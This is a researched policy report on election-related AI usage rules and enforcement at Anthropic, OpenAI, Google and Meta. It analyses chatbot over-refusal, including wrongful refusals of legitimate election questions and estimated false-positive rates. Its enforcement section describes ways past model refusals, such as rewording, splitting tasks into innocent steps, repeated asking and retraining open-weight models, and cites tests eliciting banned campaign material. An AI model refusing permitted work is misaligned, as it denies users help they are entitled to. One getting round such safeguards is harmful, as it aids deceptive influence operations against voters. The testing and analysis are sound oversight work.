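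One of the experiments shows what can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and compared it with the feed Facebook's algorithm produced. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. A reader could easily conclude that the algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

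However, Facebook had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, and the paper didn't report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the effect of these changes. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after November 3. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually strict algorithm for about half its duration.

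To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that 10% of the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources. The algorithmic feed's share would then be 41% lower, or about 5.9%. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithm's share by 24% from November 3 onward, the ordinary algorithm would have averaged about 6.8% over the whole experiment, which is still 32% lower than the chronological feed. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and false claims may have surged after the vote.

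Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They pointed out that they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results, and agreed that readers shouldn't apply the findings to other periods. The two sides disagreed more about what readers of the paper should have been told than about the numbers. Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team hadn't discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

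Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could change its algorithm to influence a study, though nothing in this account suggests that Meta did, since it had the election itself to worry about. Platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms the way academics register their plans before an experiment starts. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

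The newest study in the series has a similar weakness. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that the average user saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, but a small minority saw much more. In an experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers, removing these sources' posts from half of the participants' feeds had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes.

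The study counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, objects in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the study therefore measured exposure only to sources that Meta's system had detected. Misleading posts that the system missed counted as trustworthy, and they may matter far more than the detected ones. For COVID vaccines, an earlier estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading content at 46 times that of flagged content. That ratio may not hold for elections, but the study can't rule out something similar. Rizoiu also notes that 12 of the study's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics had the final say over the text.

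Meta has since ended its fact-checking program in the United States, so nobody can repeat the experiment there. The decision removed both an enforcement tool and one of the few ways to measure enforcement.

### Seventy-one examples of AI in an election

The loss of data hampered research on AI during the 2024 US election. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes how two centers at New York University tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI-generated political content with the American Association of Political Consultants. They collected 71 examples, many of which the national press had already covered.

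The platforms were only partly responsible for the low number. The team had hoped that consultants would submit their own work, but very few did, perhaps because voters dislike the use of AI in campaigns. Research assistants then searched the ad archives of Meta and Google. Both companies label some political ads that contain AI-generated material, but the label was a small gray line on the ad itself. It didn't appear in the data that researchers could download, so the assistants had to look through the ads one at a time.

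Three other collections also had fewer than 100 examples each, and a group at Purdue University that included posts by ordinary users found just under 500 going back to 2017. The material was hard to find, so these totals can't be used to estimate how much existed. Brennen and colleagues agree that the worst predictions about AI in 2024 didn't come true, but they think the data are too limited to support the popular view that AI hardly mattered.

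They propose a simple fix: adding a column to the downloadable data that records whether an ad used AI. Researchers could then count labeled ads in minutes. But the labels depend partly on advertisers' disclosures, so the column would still miss AI ads that advertisers didn't disclose, unless the platform detected them.

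## What political uses do AI developers forbid, and how have the rules changed?

By April 2024, most AI developers had a written rule against false information, but few had one against political campaigning. Klyman reviewed 30 developers' usage policies and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly barred misinformation or disinformation, and 21 named child sexual abuse and similar harms to children. Only nine explicitly restricted political content, all from companies Klyman classes as startups: Anthropic, Character.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Midjourney, OpenAI, Perplexity, Stability AI and Twelve Labs. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such restriction. Google and Meta made money from political ads, which may have made them reluctant to turn campaigns away, but Klyman's count can't confirm that motive.

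The counts also don't distinguish strong rules from weak ones. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned all misinformation, whereas the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates banned only verifiable disinformation meant to cause harm. All 30 developers banned unlawful content, so even those with no political rule banned content that violated election law. Klyman suggests that misinformation bans were so common because some developers responded more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability.

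A truthful fundraising email breaks a ban on campaigning but not a ban on false information. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their bans on deception since 2024, but they have changed how much honest campaigning they allow, each in a different direction.

### How Anthropic narrowed its ban

From September 2023, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using Claude, the company's model, for targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, or for political advocacy or lobbying. These restrictions didn't apply to individuals, so a campaign volunteer could ask Claude for a leaflet without breaking them. Yet five months later, in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it didn't allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns. It explained that it was taking "a cautious approach" because generative AI was new.

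In June 2024 Anthropic expanded its written rule beyond that description. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade all users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", soliciting votes or donations, or lobbying officials. The company said the revision clarified what counted as campaigning and lobbying. The new rule was clearer, but also much broader. Read literally, it barred a student from asking for help with a letter to the local paper in favor of a bike lane. A month before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) confirmed that nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue.

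Anthropic gave up most of this ban in 2025. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), it had chosen broad restrictions because it didn't know how AI-generated content would influence democratic processes, and it still took those risks seriously. But users had complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, Anthropic therefore prohibited only political uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the targeting rule as barring "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

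That rule lasted 14 months. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version that would take effect on November 12, nine days after the US midterms. The new version has no general ban on targeting voters. Under the heading of democratic processes, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now lists five kinds of prohibited use:

- automated messages to voters or officials at scale that hide their artificial origin
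- content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, campaign, election authority or news outlet
- false or misleading political information
- disruption of voting, counting or certification
- the use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting or taking part in politics

A campaign can now use Claude to write a different message for every voter, as long as it is honest about who it is and what it says.

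Anthropic's new policy loosened the rule on targeting and added more detailed rules on deception, which gave journalists grounds to describe it in opposite ways. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. Rijo stressed that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalized targeting.

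The company said that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, but it gathered the restrictions from several sections into one. The new section forbids users to conceal who is sponsoring a message meant to influence public opinion. It also forbids them to create supposedly independent websites for search engines and AI systems to draw on, or to sell any of these services to others. An oil company that hid behind a front group in ads written with Claude would break the rule on sponsors, even if Facebook accepted the group's name on the ads' labels.

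Anthropic also lowered its threshold for acting against users. Rijo points out that the old policy let the company restrict access if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only a suspicion. The new policy adds warnings to the list of possible responses.

None of this was in force "ahead of the midterms". The delay probably mattered little for the rules on deception if Anthropic had already prohibited the conduct, but it meant that the old ban on targeting applied for the whole campaign.

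Anthropic also loosened a rule outside its election section. In 2024 and 2025, it classed automatically generated journalism as a high-risk use, so a qualified person had to review it and readers had to be told that AI was involved. The 2026 list of high-risk uses omits journalism. A website that publishes automated stories about local candidates must still avoid falsehoods and can't pose as a real news outlet, but Anthropic no longer requires an editor to read each story first.

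### The clause for government customers

Unlike the 2023 policy, the June 2024 policy has a clause that lets Anthropic adapt its restrictions, by contract, to the "public mission and legal authorities" of certain government customers. Anthropic itself judges whether the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The 2026 policy keeps the clause word for word.

Such a clause makes sense because an agency that investigates foreign propaganda may need to do things that look like violations, such as analyzing the communications of people who haven't consented. Anthropic has given foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, and said that its ban on disinformation campaigns, among other prohibitions, would still apply. Since this was only an example, it's unclear whether those prohibitions would apply under every government contract.

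The clause doesn't exempt the election rules from adjustment either. This gap in the wording isn't evidence that any agency has used Claude to influence an election, but outsiders couldn't tell if one had. Klyman warned in 2024 that when developers negotiate restrictions in private contracts, they and their clients know which uses are permitted, while regulators and the public may not. Facebook's cross-check program created a similar problem, though Anthropic at least says in its policy that exceptions may exist.

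### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI has banned campaigning since 2023 but has changed how it defines the term. Its 2023 policy barred users from producing campaign material in high volumes or aiming it at particular demographic groups. Its January 2024 election plan focused on people who built applications for campaigning and lobbying. By 2026 OpenAI defined political campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restriction applies to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

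OpenAI gives no number for "scaled". The AI21 Labs policy that Klyman examined did, barring anyone from automatically posting its model's output where more than 100 people might see it. A number is easy to apply, though it would be hard to justify setting the limit at exactly 100. OpenAI uses examples instead. It forbids campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts and personalized ads, and it tells campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution.

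OpenAI's definition of campaigning leaves out most issue advertising, much as Google's definition of an election ad did. A message urging voters to support a carbon tax counts as campaigning only if the tax is on the ballot. A similar message aimed at Congress may fall under OpenAI's separate ban on lobbying. Anthropic's 2024 rule covered both messages because it named issues and positions as well as candidates. Its 2026 rule covers them only if they are untruthful or hide their sponsor.

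OpenAI has changed its reason for the ban. In January 2024, it wanted to learn more about personalized persuasion before allowing these uses. It now says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the ban continues while the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies develop norms for AI in politics. These reasons all suggest a temporary rule, but OpenAI hasn't named a finding or an event that would end it, so it could drop the ban next year or keep it for a decade without contradicting itself.

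OpenAI was more specific about advertising, which it had recently started selling. It announced that it would accept no political ads "this cycle", according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Even Twitter's 2019 ban on political ads, which had no end date, lasted little more than three years. OpenAI's commitment covers only the current elections, so the company could sell political ads in 2028 without breaking that commitment.

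### Google and Meta

Google dealt with elections mainly by limiting its model rather than its users. It announced in December 2023 that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot would answer, and during 2024 the chatbot, by then called Gemini, referred many such questions to Google Search. These limits protected users from wrong answers about candidates and voting, but Google's usage policy had no rule against campaigning when Klyman examined it. A campaign could have Gemini draft its emails without breaking any Google rule on political content, even though Gemini might not answer when asked who was running for governor.

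Anthropic was similarly cautious at the time. In February 2024, it said that it hadn't trained Claude recently enough to answer questions about specific elections, and that it would offer Americans who asked about voting a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. It was more confident by 2026, when its *An update on our election safeguards* argued that models could be "a positive force for the democratic process" if they answered such questions accurately and impartially. OpenAI went further and added official voting information and live vote counts to ChatGPT for the midterms.

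Meta put its restrictions in the license for its open-weight Llama models. Klyman found 44 restrictions in the Llama 2 license, close to OpenAI's 46, but none of Meta's covered political content. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used the same license. A campaign could therefore have adapted one of these models to write personalized messages to voters without breaking any rule on campaigning. The license also made users responsible for legal claims arising from what they did with the model. Some developers imposed even fewer conditions, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, which released Grok-1 under a standard software license with no restrictions on use.

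### Four requests from one campaign

Suppose a state senate candidate wants help with four tasks. Everything the campaign plans to say is true, and it signs its own messages. The table gives the most natural reading of each policy.

| Request | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for the candidate to deliver | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
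| Write a fundraising email to 50,000 supporters | Banned | Banned | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Write texts tailored to mothers, which a staff member checks before sending | Banned | Banned | Probably banned | Probably allowed |
| Run a public chatbot that promotes the candidate and tells voters it is AI | Banned | Banned | Probably allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI allows help with speeches and other remarks that a person will deliver, including scripts and talking points. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned promoting a candidate in any form, so it covered a campaign speech even if a person would deliver it.

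OpenAI lists campaign emails among its prohibited uses. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed requests for donations, but its later versions don't. Both later versions ban automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin, which leaves a small doubt about whether a campaign may send an email without mentioning that Claude drafted it. But calling the email automated seems a stretch if a staff member edits it and decides to send it.

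The companies differ most over the texts to mothers. OpenAI prohibits messages written for particular segments of voters "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", so the staff member's check makes no difference. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, whether the texts were allowed depended on how the campaign found the mothers. Picking them out of a voter database counted as targeting people based on individual data, but sending one message about childcare to everyone who had signed up for a parents' newsletter arguably didn't. Anthropic's 2026 policy drops that restriction, but its general rules on privacy and surveillance still apply. The campaign can use a list it holds lawfully, but it can't have Claude monitor women's online activity without their consent to find out which ones have children.

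OpenAI bans public campaign chatbots, while Anthropic requires them to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each conversation or in the product's interface. Anthropic's 2025 policy is less clear than its 2026 policy about whether these chatbots are allowed, because it also banned "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", which might have covered a chatbot that constantly asked for votes. In February 2024, Anthropic had specifically ruled out chatbots that pretend to be the candidate. The 2026 policy forbids systems that "falsely appear" to speak for a real candidate, which seems to allow one that the candidate has approved and that voters know is AI.

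The 2023 policies would have led to different answers again. OpenAI's would have forbidden the email because of its volume and the texts because of their audience, but it would have allowed a single speech, so the company's rules on these three requests have hardly changed in three years. Anthropic's would have barred a consulting firm from making any of the four requests, but its ban on campaigning didn't cover a volunteer working alone. The policy didn't make clear whether a candidate's own campaign counted as a business.

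A campaign can now turn to Anthropic for the three requests that OpenAI forbids. This limits what any one company's ban can achieve, because if the campaign is willing to switch, the ban affects which company's model writes the texts more than whether voters receive them.

### Is OpenAI's line arbitrary?

Campaign consultants could fairly complain that OpenAI's rule depends on how a campaign delivers a message rather than on how many voters it reaches or how persuasive it is. If 200 volunteers each read a script to 100 voters over the phone, OpenAI allows the script because people deliver it. But OpenAI forbids the campaign from sending the same words to the same 20,000 voters by text message.

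Some requests fit both a permitted use and a prohibited one. OpenAI lists translation as a permitted task but prohibits workflows that adapt messages at scale. These rules could be read as either allowing or forbidding a campaign to use AI to translate an email it wrote itself into Spanish.

The best defense of the line is that human delivery takes work and willing people, and the ban stops AI from removing that requirement. To make those 20,000 calls, the campaign has to find 200 people willing to say the words aloud, and a volunteer who finds the script dishonest or cruel can refuse. Software can write and send text messages without anyone having to agree to deliver them.

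But this restriction is harder on some campaigns than on others. A well-funded candidate can pay people to write separate messages for mothers, veterans and farmers, while a challenger with two staff members may need AI to do so. In 2019, strategists in both parties made a similar objection to Google's limits on ad targeting.

### Rollbacks or corrections?

Anthropic narrowed its rules in 2025 and again in 2026, so both changes were rollbacks. A rollback can still be an improvement if the old rule forbade harmless uses and the new one still covers the harm that mattered.

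The 2025 change mostly passes that test. Anthropic's old ban covered ordinary political expression, including the letter about the bike lane, which few people would want a software company to forbid. The new version kept the prohibitions on deception, disruption and voter targeting, but a campaign could now use Claude to produce honest mass emails and lobbying letters. People who worry about AI-written messages overwhelming voters and officials will see that as a loss even if every message is true.

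The 2026 change is harder to defend as a correction, because it removed a rule aimed at a specific risk. Since before the 2024 election, Anthropic had tested whether its models would help with voter profiling and targeting. When it narrowed the policy in 2025, it said it still prohibited activity that is "misleading or invasive", and the ban on targeting was the part that covered invasive campaigning. The new section on deceptive campaigns doesn't replace that ban, because a message can be truthful and openly sponsored and still exploit what a campaign knows about one person's fears.

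Critics of personalized campaigning also object that it happens out of sight. A candidate can promise lower taxes to one group and better schools to another, and neither group sees the other's message. Google made a similar argument for its 2019 limits on targeting. The problem is worse with AI-written texts than with ads, because no public archive stores the texts.

One argument against banning voter targeting is that campaigns have long sent different letters to different voters, which is generally legal. A developer's ban also restrains the wrong people, since a campaign with a lawyer would have obeyed Anthropic's targeting rule and a covert operation would have ignored it. Klyman argues that usage policies may restrain companies, which worry about legal risk, but are unlikely to change how the average individual behaves. Facebook's system of self-declaration had the same weakness. If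 Anthropic can't stop dishonest campaigns from targeting voters, there is a case for concentrating on deception instead, because honest campaigns lose nothing by obeying a rule against it.

Public opinion offers this view some support. In a Rainey Center poll reported by Campaigns & Elections, 62% of voters named false or misleading content as their greatest concern about AI in politics. But these voters may also object to targeting, even if it isn't their greatest concern.

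Anthropic described most of its 2026 updates as clarifications of existing rules. That is accurate for the section on deception, but dropping the ban on targeting was a substantive change. The company was more open about it than Twitter was about its unannounced rollback in March 2021. Anthropic published the new policy five weeks before it took effect, and it keeps old versions online so that anyone can compare them. It also waited until the midterms were over, so the rules didn't change in the final weeks of the campaigns. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic dropped the ban. It might have waited whether it had concluded the ban was a mistake or wanted campaigns as customers before 2028.

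For a campaign that wants to send tailored messages, OpenAI's rule is at least as strict as it was in 2023, so the changes are not clearly a rollback. OpenAI defined campaigning as scaled messaging, which confirmed that people may use ChatGPT for speeches, research and internal planning. That makes the ban look narrower, but OpenAI also made explicit that the ban covers everyone and applies even when a human reviews the output.

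## How do AI developers enforce these rules, and how well does it work?

Suppose the state senate campaign asks ChatGPT for the texts to mothers anyway. OpenAI has several chances to stop it. The model may refuse, software may block the request or the answer, and an employee who reviews the account may close it. Developers combine these methods because each uses different information, so if a campaign gets past one, another may still catch it.

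### What each layer can catch

The first layer is the model itself. Mozilla (2024) describes two ways to make a model refuse forbidden requests. A developer can reward refusals during training or state the rule in a system prompt, the written instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation. Both methods depend on what the user types. A request for "fundraising texts aimed at moms" on behalf of a candidate reveals its purpose. If a staff member instead asks for a friendly message to parents about childcare costs and adds the candidate's name later by hand, nothing in the request shows that the message is for a campaign. A system prompt also covers only one product. A company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model normally writes its own instructions, so OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT don't apply.

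Classifiers run alongside the model and score requests, answers or both. They can take quantity into account, which a model answering one request usually can't. In 2023 OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that appeared related to election campaigns or lobbying. Such a classifier suits a rule about scale better than refusals do. But it can still only use the words in the text, and a flu shot campaign shares many of those words with a Senate campaign.

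An employee who reviews an account can see what one customer has asked for over days or weeks. Forty versions of the same appeal, each for a different group of voters, look far more suspicious together than separately. But the record may not last long. Mozilla quoted an OpenAI privacy policy under which the company could keep business customers' requests and answers for up to 30 days to identify abuse. A campaign can also spread its requests across several staff members' personal accounts.

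None of these methods can track text after it leaves the service. If a staff member copies a message into a texting program, OpenAI can't see whether it went to one person or to 50,000. This is a particular problem for OpenAI because its ban depends on scale and on how a campaign delivers its messages, and OpenAI has to infer both from what happens before delivery.

Investigators can recover some of that missing information. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that looks for coordinated abuse. Such a team can connect seemingly unrelated accounts and compare their output with posts elsewhere, so it may uncover a network even when each request looked harmless. This work takes time and skilled people, which companies are more likely to devote to a foreign propaganda operation than to a state senate campaign that sent tailored texts.

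The last layer is marks that identify AI-made images after they leave the service. Some are records attached to the image file, which a screenshot removes. Others are faint patterns in the image itself, which survive more handling but require a matching detector. In 2024 the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called on AI companies to embed markers that let the public trace where content came from. A mark can show which company's tool made an image, but an obvious parody and a fake photograph of ballot fraud would carry the same mark. No comparable mark for short text messages reliably survives copying and rewording.

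### Anthropic's test of its own models

In April 2026, Anthropic published unusually specific figures on how well its models follow its election rules. It tested them with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic education materials. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

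If each prompt counted once, 99.8% means Sonnet made one mistake. Anthropic didn't say whether Sonnet fulfilled one of the 300 harmful requests, a miss rate of 0.33%, or refused one of the 300 legitimate requests, a false-positive rate of 0.33%.

Opus's perfect score on 300 harmful prompts rules out a true failure rate above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, assuming failures are independent. A model that failed on 1% of harmful prompts would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of getting a perfect score. The test is much weaker evidence against smaller failure rates, since a model that failed once in 1,000 harmful prompts would get a perfect score about 74% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, 100,000 harmful requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

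Even that limit holds only for prompts like the ones Anthropic used. Someone who wants false election material can reword a request until it works, and people who do this professionally may not write like the users on whom Anthropic based its prompts. Anthropic also wrote and graded the test itself. It published the dataset for a separate test of political bias but did not announce a release of the 600 election prompts.

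The even split between harmful and legitimate prompts is sensible for a test, but real users mostly ask legitimate questions. Suppose one election request in 1,000 is harmful, and Sonnet's single mistake was a wrongful refusal. Out of a million requests, Sonnet would correctly refuse 1,000 and wrongly refuse about 3,330, so 77% of its refusals would be mistakes.

The test also provides little evidence about whether a developer could enforce a ban like OpenAI's. Anthropic allowed ordinary campaign content by April 2026 and counted it among the legitimate requests. Claude had to recognize deception, which is often clear from the request itself, such as a request for a notice with the wrong election date. OpenAI's model has to distinguish forbidden campaign messages from permitted speeches and scripts, which can contain the same sentences.

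Both models did worse when Anthropic simulated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion with fake personas or fabricated content. These tests used longer conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of real operators. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. The lower scores make sense because an operator can divide a forbidden project into steps that each look innocent. Anthropic didn't report the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

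If attempts were independent, a 6% failure rate would give an operator who made 20 attempts a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. However, 20 attempts would also give the other layers of enforcement more activity to detect. Anthropic said that its released models run with additional monitoring and a system prompt, so the scores mainly describe the first layer.

Before it released Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without the safeguards. Anthropic thought the models would still need substantial human direction. Even so, a developer can no longer count on its models being unable to do much of this work, which makes the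 refusals more important.

### Asking ChatGPT for what OpenAI forbids

Journalists and researchers have repeatedly asked ChatGPT for campaign material that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes the first well-known test, which The Washington Post published in August 2023. The Post ran more tests in the summer of 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the Post's story at length.

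| Tester and date | Request | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, August 2023 | A message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump | Wrote it |
| Mozilla, January 2024 | Campaign ads personalized for different kinds of voters | Wrote them |
| The Washington Post, late July and early August 2026 | Fundraising texts aimed at moms, for a female veteran running for office | Wrote several |
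| The Washington Post, about a month later | The same texts | Refused |
| The Washington Post, about a month later | An email asking for donations to a specific candidate | Wrote it, then refused later the same day |

The 2023 result came five months after OpenAI had banned such material. Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the Post that the company wanted to avoid accidentally blocking permitted content, such as "campaign materials for disease prevention" or marketing for small businesses. A classifier that reacts to the word "campaign" could easily make that mistake. But the Post's prompts named Trump and Biden and asked for votes, so OpenAI could have refused them without blocking public health material.

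Mozilla ran its test on January 15, 2024, the day OpenAI published its election plans. Jesse McCrosky, an independent researcher working with Mozilla, generated personalized ads in about five minutes with an ordinary paid account and no special tricks. McCrosky concluded that OpenAI had apparently not used training or a system prompt to enforce this rule, but acknowledged that moderators might review such requests afterward. OpenAI hadn't responded when Mozilla published the result.

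These tests covered only the first layer, but they show that OpenAI published a rule against targeted campaign material and then made little or no use of the most direct way to enforce it for at least ten months.

By 2026, ChatGPT was refusing some of these requests. When it declined to write the texts to mothers, it offered general fundraising language instead and explained that it couldn't aim political messages at a demographic group, which accurately describes OpenAI's rule. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the weeks between the two tests, much as Facebook improved after Global Witness showed it the false ads it had approved in Brazil.

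The email makes that conclusion less certain. ChatGPT reversed itself on the same prompt within a day, so its reversal on the texts might also have been chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can comply with a request one time and refuse it the next. The email may also have been harder to judge, because OpenAI bans "scaled" messaging and it's impossible to tell from one email how many people will receive it. To measure a refusal rate, a tester would have to send each prompt many times on different days.

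Inconsistent refusals are of limited use against someone who keeps trying. If ChatGPT refuses a request half the time, a user who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer. The refusals would mainly stop people who accept the first one, and those people might have obeyed the rule anyway.

The Post and Mozilla also reported only cases where ChatGPT failed to refuse requests that OpenAI prohibits. Neither reported how often it refused requests that OpenAI allows, such as help with a speech, so their findings can't show whether the company has avoided the mistakes that worried Malfacini.

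In August 2026 the Brennan Center published a brief on AI and election disinformation, which Hendrix (2026) discussed with one of its authors, Lawrence Norden, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the center found ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to decline requests for images that play on familiar conspiracy theories, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes and large numbers of noncitizens voting. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI had blocked requests for pictures of the candidates. A safeguard that blocks pictures of real politicians won't stop a picture of an invented election worker, which may do more to make people doubt the count.

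### When a chatbot won't discuss elections

A much simpler rule is to decline election questions, as Google's chatbot did in 2024. Microsoft adopted this rule too. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, had found factual errors in 30% of Microsoft Copilot's answers to simple election questions, according to its later study *Chatbots*. Both companies added the refusals under pressure from that investigation, another one, and a request for information from the European Commission.

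AI Forensics tested how consistently chatbots refused to answer election questions. In July 2024 it reported that Gemini refused 98% of the time and Copilot only 50%, while the web version of ChatGPT had no additional election safeguard of this kind. It also found significant differences between languages. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe the wider project, which covered ten languages and the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections.

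These refusals don't involve campaigns misusing a chatbot, but they show how well developers enforce an easy rule, since a model only has to recognize the topic, not guess what the user intends. Google's 98% suggests that a developer can enforce such a rule quite reliably. Microsoft adopted much the same rule and enforced it half the time, so an easy rule doesn't guarantee good enforcement. The rule also makes the chatbot turn away people who just want to know when the polls close.

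Outside testing appears to have helped. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, studied chatbots during three German state elections in 2024 and reported that it had substantially improved the reliability of Copilot's safeguards in German. Limited access to data hampered its investigations of other chatbots. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a test of six chatbots on German elections, found that Gemini and Copilot declined to answer questions about the electoral process in every language tested. Most of the others answered, with mixed results. ChatGPT Turbo gave two false or misleading answers out of 30, and ChatGPT 4.0 gave six.

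By 2026, developers were more willing to let their models answer voters, and audits were examining the quality of the answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) sent 400 prompts about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, to each of six developers' default models. A quarter of the prompts were adversarial and concerned disputed claims or past controversies. This test was far larger than the Post's, but it examined what chatbots tell voters. No outside audit of comparable size has tested whether developers enforce their rules on campaigns.

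### Two firms that attracted OpenAI's attention

The best-known early enforcement actions didn't depend on refusals or classifiers. In 2023, the company FiscalNote announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to boost productivity in the "multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". OpenAI, whose policy prohibited lobbying products, told FiscalNote that it couldn't advertise using ChatGPT for politics. According to Semafor, the lines then disappeared from the press release, and an editor's note explained that ChatGPT could be used solely for "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

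FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules. One of the two products involved, VoterVoice, helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI didn't object to the other product, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their email campaigns. The visible result was a change in how FiscalNote described its business, but it is harder to tell from a corrected press release whether the business itself changed.

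OpenAI was stricter with a startup called Delphi. In January 2024, Delphi built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Representative Dean Phillips, for a super PAC supporting his presidential run. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate that spending with the candidate. Citing the Post, The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reported that Delphi could no longer use OpenAI's platform.

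This was a serious penalty for a small company. It may have mattered less to the super PAC, which reportedly planned to try again with an open-source alternative. With an open-weight model, OpenAI would have no account to close and no conversations to review. The model's developer may have trained it to refuse some requests, but users can often undo that with further training.

Both companies were easy to notice because FiscalNote issued a press release and Dean.Bot was meant to attract attention under a politician's name. OpenAI may have closed other accounts that nobody heard about, so two cases can't show how often it enforced the rule. The cases do give other firms a reason to keep quiet. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who has advised campaigns on AI, told the Post in 2026 that campaigns commonly use it to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that "no one is going to go around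 saying, 'I'm using AI.'"

### What campaigns did in 2026

The Post found that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 political action committees and parties had listed payments for OpenAI subscriptions in their financial disclosures. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Two candidates reported using the subscription for advertising.

None of this proves that a candidate broke OpenAI's rules. The company lets campaigns use ChatGPT for research, speeches and internal planning, and a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that its members mainly used AI for internal tasks. Fifty-seven percent used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. When a bookkeeper writes "advertising" on a form, it might mean anything from testing slogans to producing hundreds of personalized ads.

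But OpenAI could easily have started with the filings. Candidates have to identify themselves to the election authorities, so the company could have compared its customer list with public records and reviewed the accounts that matched. Facebook missed a similar opportunity when it didn't check undeclared ads from pages that described themselves as political. OpenAI may have made such a comparison without announcing it. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reported on October 28, six days before the vote, that the company was watching for uses that violated its terms and for its models acting on their own in harmful ways.

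Reviewing the declared customers would still have missed many others. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use ChatGPT. They also expected campaigns to leave more AI-made advertising to super PACs as Election Day approached, as they already do with negative ads. The account that produced a message might then be in the name of a consultant or an outside group instead of a candidate.

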